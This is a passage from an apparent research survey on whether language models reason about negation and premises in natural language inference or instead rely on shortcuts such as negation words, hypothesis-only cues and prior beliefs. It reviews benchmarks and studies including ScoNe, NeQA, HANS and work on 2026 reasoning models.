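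GPT-4's zero-shot drop shrank from 31 points to 23, but about half of that came from a lower score on the Standard pairs. Its few-shot results are better evidence that reasoning helps with negation. Reasoning raised the few-shot score on the negation set by almost 18 points and left the Standard score nearly unchanged, which cut the drop from 34 points to 16. Gemini-Pro's drop also shrank a lot with both zero-shot and few-shot prompts. Mistral-7B's zero-shot drop doubled because reasoning helped it far more on the Standard pairs than on the negation set. Reasoning also slightly widened the drop for both Llama 3 models, from 10.6 to 12.9 points for the smaller and from 14.8 to 16.9 for the larger.

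A model that follows the negation cue should wrongly answer "contradiction" more often, so a lower score alone doesn't show that it followed the cue. Yuan and colleagues report that GPT-4 and LLaMA2-13B gave this answer more often on the negation set. LLaMA2-13B's accuracy didn't fall, possibly because the shift offset its usual preference for "entailment". Yuan and colleagues published label counts only for the zero-shot prompt without reasoning, so we can't tell whether reasoning made GPT-4 less likely to answer "contradiction" or helped it in some other way.

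### Doubtful truths and extra words

Two of the six clauses are not logical truths. "Nothing comes from nothing" is a contested philosophical principle, and "history never change" is ungrammatical and arguably false. If a clause might be false, the premise no longer guarantees the whole hypothesis, and a careful reasoner may rightly answer "neutral" where the answer key has "entailment". About a third of the pairs are entailments, and about a third of those received a doubtful clause, so roughly 11% of the answers are disputable. That is too little to explain GPT-4's zero-shot drop of 31 points, but it could explain much of the 16-point drop that remained with few-shot reasoning. Reasoning might even lower the score by leading a model to correctly question a doubtful clause.

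The clause also makes the hypothesis longer and introduces an unrelated topic. Naik and colleagues used "and true is true" as a control clause without a negation word. The Shortcut Suite has no such control, but part of its Position set comes close, repeating a clause such as "red is red" five times at the end of the hypothesis. The published scores for each position appear to come from the zero-shot reasoning prompt, since their averages are within about two points of that prompt's results.

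GPT-4 scored 71.2% on these padded pairs and 58.3% when the hypothesis ended in a single negated clause, so the negated clause lowered its score more than a much longer addition without negation did. For each of the other seven models, the two scores were within five points of each other, and Gemini-Pro and LLaMA2-70B did slightly worse with the padding. Their drops on the negation set may therefore have little to do with negation.

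Yuan and colleagues also added the negation clauses to film reviews and asked models whether each review was positive or negative. Whether history changes doesn't affect a review's sentiment, so the doubtful clauses are less likely to make the answer key wrong. The models labelled more reviews negative, but accuracy fell by only 0.7 to 8 points, and by less than three for GPT-4. Yuan and colleagues ran this test only without reasoning.

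### ScoNe

*ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) varies whether a negation affects the inference, so it can test understanding that adding irrelevant clauses can't. Falling off a horse doesn't entail falling off a racehorse, because it may have been some other horse. But "The cowboy did not fall off a horse" does entail "The cowboy did not fall off a racehorse". The negation reverses the inference because the mention of the horse is within its scope, the part of the sentence it applies to. In "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse", the "not" applies to something else and doesn't affect the inference. In "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse", the two negations cancel out.

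ScoNe has 1,202 sets of six such pairs, each pair labeled entailment or neutral. She et al. tested text-davinci-003, an OpenAI GPT-3.5 model, with six prompts, each with and without demonstrations. Their reasoning prompt had the model continue from "Let's think logically step by step. The premise basically tells us that", so that it would begin by restating the premise. The table compares this prompt with the best prompt that asked for a direct answer. The last row shows a program that ignores negations. Figures are percentages, and guessing would give 50%.

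| Prompt | No negation | One, irrelevant | Two, irrelevant | Two, cancelling | One, relevant | One relevant, one irrelevant | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, direct | 98 | 86 | 80 | 43 | 66 | 47 | 70 |
| Zero-shot, reasoning | 90 | 88 | 94 | 72 | 52 | 46 | 73 |
| Few-shot, direct | 98 | 96 | 94 | 83 | 51 | 40 | 77 |
| Few-shot, reasoning | 99 | 97 | 98 | 89 | 69 | 43 | 82 |
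| Ignores negation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 66 |

Without demonstrations, reasoning raised accuracy only where ignoring negation gives the right answer. Where a single negation reverses the inference, accuracy fell from 66% to 52%. With demonstrations, reasoning raised accuracy on these items from 51% to 69%, but the model stayed below chance when the sentence also contained an irrelevant negation. The direct few-shot prompt did even worse on items with both negations, although each of its four demonstrations had one relevant and one irrelevant negation.

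She and colleagues compare the model's errors to those of a program that ignores negation. The comparison fits the pattern across columns better than it fits the scores, because a model that always ignored negation would get 0% in the two columns where negation matters, and this one got about half right. It evidently used the negation, but unreliably. The results also show little sign of the negation-word cue. With reasoning and demonstrations, one or two irrelevant negations lowered the model's score by no more than two points.

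As with HANS, training can replace one crude rule with another. DeBERTa, a fine-tuned model of BERT's type, scored 5% on items with a single relevant negation after training on general NLI data. Further training on pairs in which one negation always reverses the inference raised that score to 100%, but the model then scored only 9% on negations that cancel each other, apparently because it had learned that any negation reverses the answer. Training on ScoNe itself raised every score to 100%.

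In a second test, text-davinci-003 completed 74 sets of three short stories. In one set, for example, Glen has to take calculus and either does or doesn't like maths. Without any reasoning, 92% of the completions fitted the story, rising to 95% with demonstrations. She and her colleagues conclude that the model can reason about negation but performs poorly when the problem is posed as an NLI question. The story test may also be easier to pass, however, because a story allows many acceptable endings and an NLI item has only one correct label.

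### NeQA and the effect of model size

NeQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with a negation added, drew attention because larger models did worse on it. In the example from *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the question is what a beagle is *not* a type of, and the options are "dog" and "pigeon". Most of the model series tested in that paper scored lowest at their largest size.

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, explain this by splitting the task into answering the original question and understanding the negation. Suppose a model answers the original question correctly with probability *p* and takes the negation into account with probability *q*. If the two are independent, its accuracy on a negated question with two options is

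*q* · *p* + (1 − *q*) · (1 − *p*).

When *q* is zero, accuracy is 1 − *p*, so a model that learns more facts gets more negated questions wrong. Raising *p* from 60% to 90% lowers accuracy from 40% to 10%. If *q* then rises to 90% as well, accuracy rises to 82%. In their measurements, *p* rose steadily with model size, while *q* stayed low and then climbed sharply. As models get larger, accuracy can therefore fall, rise, or fall and then rise, depending on the size at which *q* climbs.

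Zhang and colleagues tested four model families on 100 negated questions, chosen because larger models did better on the original versions without negation. Accuracy fell with model size in three families under a plain zero-shot prompt, but rose with size in all four under few-shot chain-of-thought prompting. The few-shot prompt added both demonstrations and reasoning, so the comparison can't show which changed the trend.

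*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) separated the two using PaLM, Google's model family at the time. It used one solved example for every question, with or without the example's reasoning. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Prompt | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
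| One example, answer only | 53.7 | 54.7 | 32.7 | 61.7 |
| One example with reasoning | 53.7 | 52.7 | 69.3 | 89.0 |

Reasoning raised accuracy by 37 points for the 62-billion-parameter model and by 27 for the largest, but did not change it for the two smaller ones. This is the clearest evidence that written reasoning can help a model account for negation, because the model, the questions and the solved example were the same with and without reasoning. The pattern also matches the Llama 3 and Qwen3 results on sentence structure, where reasoning helped larger models more.

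The result has limits. Wei and colleagues wrote the reasoning by hand for this task, so it may have taught the models a procedure for two-option questions, such as finding the usual answer and picking the other one. They didn't test simply telling the models to reason. NeQA tests only whether a model overlooks a negation, not whether it takes "not" as a sign of contradiction.

### What happens inside the model

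Three 2026 studies examine the internal activity of newer models as they process negation. None compares answers with and without written reasoning, but they suggest what reasoning would have to correct.

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models 648 pairs of prompts that differ only in a negation. A typical error is completing "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". The models preferred the right word only 45% to 58% of the time on the negated prompts, compared with at least 92% on the positive ones. Adding the negation moved their preference in the right direction in at least 95% of the pairs, but often not far enough to change the answer.

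Zhou and colleagues traced the problem to attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier words to later ones. In the later layers of these models, some attention components promote words that usually go with the negated concept, such as "bird" after "fly". When the researchers blocked attention in the later layers, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. They report the best cut-off point for each model, which makes the gain look slightly larger. This shortcut relies on word association rather than on the link between "not" and "contradiction". The finding also resembles McCoy and colleagues' conclusion about BERT, that a model can have the information it needs and not use it.

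In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in more recent models. They negated questions that a model had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. The open-weight models they tested repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. In one of these models, Gemma 3 12B, negation weakened the retrieval of the original answer, but less strongly when the model repeated it. Some of the negated questions are odd enough that a model might take the "not" for a typo, so the rates may overstate the problem in ordinary text.

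Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, studied negation in NLI itself. They propose that a model first checks whether the premise and the hypothesis describe the same event, then compares their polarity, that is, whether each sentence affirms or denies the event. With polarity *p* equal to +1 for an affirmed event and −1 for a denied one, and *m* equal to 1 if the events match and 0 if they don't, the answer depends on

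*r* = *m* · *p*(premise) · *p*(hypothesis).

The answer is "true" if *r* is +1, "false" if it is −1 and "unknown" if it is 0. "John did not visit PlaceA" makes "John visited PlaceA" false but leaves "John visited PlaceB" unknown. If both sentences contain "did not" and describe the same event, the answer is "true", but a model that relied on the negation-word cue would output "false".

Qwen3-8B gave nearly perfect answers on such pairs. Doan and colleagues then added two irrelevant sentences to the premise and switched negations on and off. A change to the relevant sentence moved the model's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as a change to an irrelevant one. So an 8-billion-parameter model can ignore an irrelevant "not" in sentences this simple without writing any reasoning. But four of the seven models they tried scored below 60% when the events didn't match.

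To test whether the model computes these quantities, the researchers replaced part of its internal activity on one prompt with the corresponding part from another. If that part encodes the polarity of the hypothesis, the swap should change the answer exactly as the formula predicts. In Qwen3-8B it did so 88% of the time for the hypothesis and 70% for the premise, even on the least favourable of several control comparisons. This is good causal evidence that the model uses something like polarity, but the method can't establish that it uses only this procedure. The findings from these sentences carried over only partly to MNLI, where wording and grammar vary much more.

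### When two negations are not equivalent

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". For example, if Savir must be at the party, it is probable that he will be there. Each question was negated in two ways, "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it not correct that…?", and the same answer counted as right for both. Gemma 4 12B scored 77.6% with "incorrect" and 13.7% with "not correct", while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% and 17.5%.

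The two questions have the same literal meaning, but English speakers often use "Is it not correct that…?" to ask for agreement, and then "yes" means that the statement is correct. This ambiguity, which Hasan and colleagues acknowledge, probably explains most of the largest gaps, because a confused model would score near 50%, not the 14% that Gemma scored. If we score Gemma's answers by the conversational reading, it gets about 86% right, more than with the unambiguous wording. So the 64-point gap shows that negated questions can be a poor test, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the models understand negation.

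A fairer comparison is between "Is it true that…?" and "Is it false that…?", since neither invites agreement in this way. The 29 models averaged 71% accuracy with "true" and 58% with "false", so negating the question still lowered accuracy. Hasan and colleagues turned off written reasoning wherever a model allowed it and set OpenAI's open-weight models to their lowest reasoning level, so these results describe direct or nearly direct answers.

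### Recent models that reason

No one seems to have published scores on ScoNe, NeQA or the Shortcut Suite's negation set for a 2026 model with thinking on and off. The most relevant results for models that write out their reasoning come from *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models can follow a stated definition of "not". Its problems contain rules such as "b is true if c is not true", and some of the rules form a circle. The answer to a circular problem is "undefined" under one definition and "yes" or "no" under others.

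Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every problem in the main test correctly when told which definition to use. Bao and colleagues also checked the written reasoning and found that both models applied the definitions correctly. OpenAI's older o4-mini got 94.8% right. In most of its errors, it correctly worked out that the circle was undefined, then treated "undefined" as "false" in the next step.

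A model can write out its steps and still make many errors. DeepSeek-R1-32B, which is trained to reason, scored between 31% and 72% depending on the definition. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model of the same size without that training, scored between 59% and 74%. The two differ in more than their reasoning, and Bao and colleagues did not test any model both with and without reasoning, so the newest models' perfect scores could come from their written steps, better training, or both.

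## Answering from the hypothesis alone

The classifiers of 2018 learned hypothesis-only cues during fine-tuning. These cues were writing habits in the dataset, such as the link between "sleeping" and contradiction. A large language model with a zero-shot prompt gets no such fine-tuning, although the dataset may have been part of its pretraining text. However, its broad world knowledge may indicate whether a hypothesis is true. For example, it might answer "entailment" for the hypothesis that Google owns YouTube because the statement is true, whatever the premise says.

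Prior beliefs about whether a hypothesis is true and annotators' writing habits affect different items. Belief has little effect in SNLI, because nobody can know before reading the premise whether "A man is asleep" is true of an unnamed man in a photo. It has even less effect in HANS, where the lawyers and actors are anonymous. Belief matters more when the sentences contain real names and facts. Writing habits can still influence a prompted model through demonstrations from SNLI or MNLI.

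### Hiding, replacing and editing the premise

A classifier trained only on hypotheses can't show what a model does when it has both sentences. Researchers can instead hide the premise from the full model at test time, but *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model trained on pairs may behave strangely when given only the hypothesis.

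Other methods keep a premise in place:

| Method | What the model reads as the premise | Sign that it relies on the hypothesis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative premise | "Something is happening." | It still recovers the original labels | The right answer is now usually "neutral" |
| Random premise | A premise from another item | Its answer doesn't change | A model that only matches words will pass |
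| Edited premise | A rewritten premise that changes the label | It keeps the old label | People have to write the items |
| Easy/hard split | The original premise | It does worse on items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong | Those items may be harder for other reasons |

*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) used edited premises. It compares the model to a person learning a task from examples that contain giveaways. Without the premises, the person has to use the giveaways, but with the premises, the person may still learn the task properly.

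One study took SNLI items that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premises by hand so that the label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts the original premise, which is set in a lush green field, but follows from the edited one, in which the ox carries her through the Sahara. A model that answered from the hypothesis alone would keep the old label and score close to 0%. RoBERTa fine-tuned on ordinary SNLI averaged 73% on the 300 edited pairs, so it was clearly using the premise, even though a copy trained only on hypotheses could reach 70% on the normal test.

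Srikanth and Rudinger write that accuracy was consistently above 70%, but RoBERTa got only 42% right on one of the six types of edit, which turned neutral pairs into entailments. Many neutral hypotheses add a purpose or detail, and these cues may have kept the model answering "neutral". So it used the premise and probably the cues as well. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input results "agnostic warning signs", which seems right, because the results show that a model could ignore the premise without showing that it does.

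### Uninformative premises

In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) replaced every premise with "Something is happening." They used 276 hypotheses from the easy part of SNLI and 285 from the hard part. A fine-tuned RoBERTa recovered the original label for 51.4% of the easy items and 28.1% of the hard ones. Ignatev and colleagues use the 23.3-point gap to estimate how much the model depends on the hypothesis.

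That estimate is probably too high. A model that understood that the premise was empty would answer "neutral" nearly every time, so its score would be roughly the share of neutral items. The published accuracies for each label imply that this share is about 32% in the easy set and 25% in the hard set. Such a model would therefore show a gap of around seven points, which leaves a still sizeable effect of about 16 points.

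Ignatev and colleagues developed the test for a different approach to NLI, in which an image generator draws the premise and GPT-4o judges the hypothesis from the picture. With the uninformative premise, that system's gap was 8.5 points, about what the mix of labels alone would produce. They didn't publish a result for GPT-4o reading the uninformative sentence as text. When GPT-4o read the real premises as text, it scored 96.3% on the easy items and 85.6% on the hard ones, while RoBERTa scored 98.9% and 83.1%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell most on neutral items, from 94.3% to 74.3%.

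A prompted model also does worse on the hard items than on the easy ones. It may have learned SNLI's patterns in pretraining, but the hard items may also be more ambiguous or misleading in some other way. A crude measure of word overlap predicts the labels slightly better on the hard set than on the easy one, so removing one cue seems to have strengthened the overlap cue.

### Random premises and the effect of demonstrations

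Elazar and colleagues took pairs that a model had labelled "entailment" or "contradiction", replaced each premise with one from another item, and measured the percentage of answers that changed, which they call attentiveness. The correct answer for two unrelated sentences is "neutral", and they confirmed this for all 50 MNLI pairs they checked by hand. They left out SNLI because "neutral" was correct only 70% of the time there, as readers tend to assume that "a man" in one caption is "the person" in the other.

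Models fine-tuned on MNLI had attentiveness scores between 47% and 82%. On RTE, an older NLI dataset with weaker hypothesis cues, all of them scored at least 97%. But strong cues don't always make models inattentive. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, a model trained on only part of the input reached 98.5% accuracy, yet models trained on the full input changed their answers about 98% of the time when part of it was swapped.

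The attentiveness of GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) on MNLI fell from 92.9% with a zero-shot prompt to 66.0% with three demonstrations and 62.0% with nine. Its accuracy on ordinary items rose over the same range, so someone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the demonstrations were helping.

Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had memorised MNLI during training. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same model was attentive when it had no demonstrations. The demonstrations could have triggered recall of the memorised data, taught the model a cue, or made it less likely to answer "neutral". The last of these would lower attentiveness without any reliance on the hypothesis.

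A follow-up experiment gives some support to this last possibility. When the researchers added mismatched pairs labelled "neutral" to the demonstrations, attentiveness rose from 66.2% to 76.7%, but accuracy on ordinary items fell from 77.4% to 66.4%. This pattern would be expected if the model had simply become more likely to answer "neutral". The same kind of data worked much better in fine-tuning, where it raised T5-large's attentiveness from 71.5% to 99.7% with no loss of accuracy.

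Elazar and colleagues also warn that a model following the word-overlap heuristic could score almost perfectly, because random pairs share few words. Such a model would fail HANS. None of these experiments compared answers with and without written reasoning.

### NLI data written by language models

Hypotheses written by language models also carry such cues, and Proebsting and Poliak (2025) found in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* that the cues are stronger than in SNLI. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B a third of SNLI's training premises and the instructions that its crowd workers had received. BERT classifiers trained only on the resulting hypotheses scored between 86% and 96%, compared with 72% on the human-written ones.

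The models repeat words much more than people do. "Swimming" occurs 16,281 times in GPT-4's training hypotheses, and 92% of those are contradictions, so the word appears in roughly a third of all the contradictions GPT-4 wrote. GPT-4 usually contradicted a photo caption by saying that someone was swimming, and Mistral by saying that someone was on a bench. In Llama's data, "Someone" occurs 4,092 times and the label is always neutral, probably because the instructions contained a neutral example with that word. A simple classifier that used only ten words labeled more than 60% of each model's hypotheses correctly, but on SNLI it did barely better than always guessing the most common label.

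Bad labels don't explain this, since Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI. A dataset can therefore pass a quality check and still be mostly solvable without its premises. Using such a dataset for demonstrations or fine-tuning gives the model a stronger cue than using SNLI would.

### When the model already believes the hypothesis

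The best evidence on belief comes from *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023), which tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) and PaLM-540B on 1,784 sentence pairs. Both sentences in a pair mention the same two things, and only the relation between them differs. The inference holds in only one direction. For example, buying YouTube entails owning it, but not the reverse.

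For each pair, the researchers first asked the model whether the hypothesis alone was true, false or unknown. They counted a hypothesis as "attested" if the model answered "true", assuming that the fact had appeared in its training text. Then they asked the NLI question. The models answered "entailment" more often for attested hypotheses, but this could happen without any such shortcut if entailed hypotheses are also true more often.

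The random-premise version removes that explanation. McKenna and colleagues kept the names and replaced the relation in the premise with one from another item. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", and the hypothesis was still that he is a politician from Texas. Almost every "entailment" is now an error. For GPT-3.5,

P(entailment | attested) = 41.3%

P(entailment | not attested) = 18.8%.

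The ratio is 2.2 for GPT-3.5, 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. In a manual check, 9.6% of the new pairs were real entailments, which accounts for some of these answers, though there is no obvious reason for real entailments to be more common among the attested hypotheses. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true made it a little more cautious, lowering the two figures to 39.0% and 17.6%, but the ratio did not change, so the bias remained.

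To show how much this can matter, the table below splits the original items by whether the model's belief agrees with the correct label. Scores run from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect separation. In the last two columns, the researchers replaced names with placeholders such as "location X".

| Model | Belief agrees | Belief disagrees | Agrees, names masked | Disagrees, names masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
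| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

When their beliefs about the hypothesis conflicted with the correct answer, LLaMA and GPT-3.5 performed close to chance. Masking the names helped all three models on those items and hurt them on the others, as expected if the names trigger recall of the fact. The effect was weaker on RTE, whose sentences are longer and more varied, and PaLM lost only 3.7 points there.

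McKenna and colleagues also replaced the original names with other real ones. GPT-3.5 had recognised 92.3% of the entailments with the original names, but recognised only 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with common ones. They infer that the more a model has read about something, the worse it is at new inferences about it. Their precision figures suggest a weaker conclusion. Since half the items are entailments, these figures imply that balanced accuracy fell from about 68% with the original names to about 65% with common ones. Replacing the names reduced correct and incorrect "entailment" answers in similar proportions. Memory seems to have pushed the model towards answering "entailment" more than it helped the model answer correctly. Unlike the answer bias in earlier sections, this push depends on the hypothesis.

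They describe a second bias, towards answering "entailment" when the premise's wording is rarer in ordinary text than the hypothesis's. This often gives the right answer, since specific words are rarer than general ones, but it isn't a hypothesis-only cue because it requires comparing both sentences.

GPT-4 showed the same weakness in a smaller test. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The experiment also doesn't test chain-of-thought prompting, because the explanations in its four demonstrations come after the labels.

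*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a remedy closer to reasoning, in which the model also considers other examples of the same inference. The paper reports better accuracy and less attestation bias, but the gain could come from the additional examples rather than from anything the model writes about them.

### Written reasoning about false conclusions

Tests of formal logic provide more evidence on whether prior beliefs still influence models' answers when they write out their reasoning. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar et al., 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, on arguments from six datasets. Each model received a chain-of-thought prompt with an instruction to rely only on the premises. On average, the models got 72% right when the conclusion agreed with common knowledge and 58% when it conflicted.

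The published comparison covers only valid arguments, so a general preference for "invalid" would lower both figures and couldn't by itself produce the gap. Longer chains of reasoning didn't widen the gap. The form of the argument mattered more. The gap was very small for simple "if A then B" arguments but more than 30 points for some forms that involve negation.

Joishy and colleagues then tried asking the model whether the conclusion was believable before asking it to reason about the argument. This halved the gap to seven points and raised overall accuracy by four. Asking for both in a single prompt brought no improvement. They also looked for the steps in the written reasoning that most influenced the answer. Without the extra question, these were mainly steps in which the model recalled facts or expressed uncertainty, which suggests that belief affected the answer partly through the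 reasoning.

So errors of this kind persist when models reason in writing. The study doesn't show whether reasoning makes them rarer, because it reports no baseline without chain-of-thought prompting.

The most recent work has the same limitation. SemEval 2026 Task 11, a competition, scored systems on how well they judged syllogisms and on their "content effect", which *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes as the influence of believability on a system's answers. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reduces the effect by stripping an argument down to its structure, much as McKenna and colleagues did by masking names. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports a high content effect for the small model Qwen3 4B, but cautions that the test set may be too small for the measure to separate a real effect from noise.

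### Multiple-choice questions without the question

The closest thing to a direct test of reasoning on partial input comes from outside NLI. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gave 12 models the answer options of exam questions without the questions. Each model answered 1,000 items from each of three tests, ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and the graduate-level Super GPQA, both with and without reasoning first. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the options alone for the six models with published figures; guessing would give 25%.

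| Model | ARC, no reasoning | ARC, reasoning | MMLU, no reasoning | MMLU, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4 | 52.9 | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3 | 48.4 | 41.7 | 44.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3 | 44.4 | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| Command R | 45.3 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 40.4 |

Models achieved most of their options-only success without reasoning. Across the 36 combinations of model and test, reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 15 when the question was missing and in 25 when it was present. (The paper's introduction gives the second number as 27.) Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort made its reasoning much longer but its options-only accuracy only slightly higher. On Super GPQA, when three models answered directly, they scored about the same with and without the question. When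 they reasoned first, they scored higher with the question than without it, which is encouraging because it suggests that they were making more use of the question.

Balepur and colleagues read 180 of the reasoning texts for ARC. Some contain plainly shallow choices, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false options, or tried to guess the missing question. When they guessed a question, it matched the real one in 83% of cases where the answer was right and 9% where it was wrong. The researchers conclude that success on partial input isn't always a flaw. They treat the reasoning texts as soft evidence about how the models chose, having first run several checks. One of these found that GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from its text more than 90% of the time.

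The parallel with NLI is loose because a single hypothesis reveals much less than four answer options. The options reveal a lot about the question, and often only one of them is a true statement, so a well-informed person could also beat chance. But "The man is asleep" can be entailed, neutral or contradicted depending on the premise, so even a skilled reader can't work out the label from the sentence alone. A model that predicts such labels better than chance must be using the writers' habits, a memory of the item or a guess at the kind of premise that usually goes with such a sentence. Written reasoning might improve that guess and so raise reasoning models' hypothesis-only scores, but Balepur and colleagues' small gains suggest a modest increase.

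Their models also had to work without the question and were prompted to use "any strategy necessary". In NLI, the concern is instead that a model will ignore a premise it has been given. Running one model on McKenna and colleagues' random premises, with and without reasoning before the label, would test that directly. No such result appears to have been published, either for the models of 2023 or for current ones with a thinking mode.

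## Whether the test items still support the conclusions drawn from them

Researchers usually take a wrong answer on a non-entailed HANS item as a sign that the model matched words instead of working out the meaning. That inference is unreliable if the label is open to dispute, or if the score depends on only a few kinds of sentence. A right answer is also weaker evidence of understanding if the model saw the test during training.

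### Where strict and everyday readings differ

HANS labels pairs like the premise "The judge knew the lawyer thanked the actor" and the hypothesis "The judge knew the lawyer" as non-entailment, because the judge knows a fact, not necessarily the person. Someone can know that Caesar crossed the Rubicon without knowing Caesar. But a reader who pictures a courthouse will probably assume that the judge and the lawyer have met. When a model answered that the judge knew the lawyer, Yuan and colleagues classed the answer as a logical fallacy. It may have been one, but a model that parsed the sentence correctly and thought the two probably knew each other would give the same answer.

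Other verbs in the same template could help distinguish these cases. "The managers heard the secretary encouraged the author" barely suggests that they heard the secretary, since anyone could have told them. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" falls between "heard" and "knew", because the lawyer may have been the doctor's source. A model that follows the subsequence heuristic should label all three verbs "entailment", while one that accepts plausible inferences as entailment should use that label more often for "knew" than for "heard". Nobody seems to have disputed the "knew" label in print.

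The word "unless" causes a similar problem. "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors helped the bankers" doesn't entail that the doctors helped, because the authors may have seen the students. In conversation, though, "unless" often introduces an exception that the speaker thinks unlikely, so a listener might reasonably conclude that the doctors did help.

In at least one case, the everyday reading agrees with HANS. HANS labels "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" as entailing "The actor slept", and most readers would agree. Strictly, however, what follows "before" need not have happened. If a guard caught a thief before he escaped, the thief didn't escape. A model that read the premise very literally would be marked wrong for a defensible answer.

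Most HANS labels don't have this problem. "The doctors visited the lawyer" doesn't imply, on any ordinary reading, that the lawyer visited the doctors. Most of the doubtful cases are constituent items, where a single word decides the label.

### How people score

McCoy and colleagues also had people label HANS items. They took 20 items from each of 114 categories, which were narrow enough to separate "believed" from "thought". Crowd workers averaged 76% correct (75% on entailed items and 77% on non-entailed ones), excluding the 105 of 200 participants who failed simple control items. In an earlier study, workers on the same platform scored 92% on MNLI. Three linguists who didn't know HANS scored 97% on the HANS items.

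The linguists' score is the best evidence for the labels. Each linguist judged one item from every category, for a total of about 340 judgements, and only about ten differed from the answer key. But linguists learn to separate what a sentence entails from what it suggests. Their agreement is therefore good evidence for the labels as strict judgements of entailment, and weaker evidence of how other people read the sentences.

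Haste and difficult grammar are more likely causes of the crowd workers' errors than loose reading. The workers whose answers counted spent 8.9 seconds on each item, and some HANS sentences are known to mislead readers. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" answered that Jerry had played the violin. Loose reading probably doesn't explain most of the errors, because it would have made the workers say "entailment" too often, and they did slightly better on the non-entailed items.

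GPT-4's zero-shot average in the Shortcut Suite is about 90% balanced accuracy, which is above the crowd's score and below the linguists'. The comparison is rough because the human sample gave more weight to templates with many possible verbs.

### Reasoning models and textbook logic

Two studies from October 2026 suggest that reasoning can change whether a model uses the strict or the everyday reading, which matters when the two give different answers. Ozeki and colleagues wrote 200 problems based on ten patterns of inference and gave each two labels, one for whether the inference is valid in textbook logic and one for whether people would normally accept it. For example, standard logic permits the step from "You are obliged to tell the truth" to "You are obliged to tell the truth or lie", but it sounds wrong to most people. People readily go from "You may have cake or fruit" to "You may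 have cake", although that step isn't valid in standard logic.

Where the two labels agreed, the four reasoning models made no errors. The table covers the problems where the labels differ. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of answers that match the everyday label, and the last is

formalist bias = % of answers matching logic − % matching the everyday label.

| Model | Logic accepts, people don't | People accept, logic doesn't | Formalist bias |
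|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning | 3 | 25 | +62 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning | 3 | 12 | +75 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 23 | 35 | +36 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 3 | 40 | +45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, chain-of-thought prompt | 25 | 93 | −41 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, chain-of-thought prompt | 43 | 48 | −12 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct, chain-of-thought prompt | 67 | 55 | −27 |

The reasoning models followed logic more often than everyday judgement, and the other models did the reverse. A general preference for "no" can't explain this, because the logical answer is "yes" in the first column and "no" in the second.

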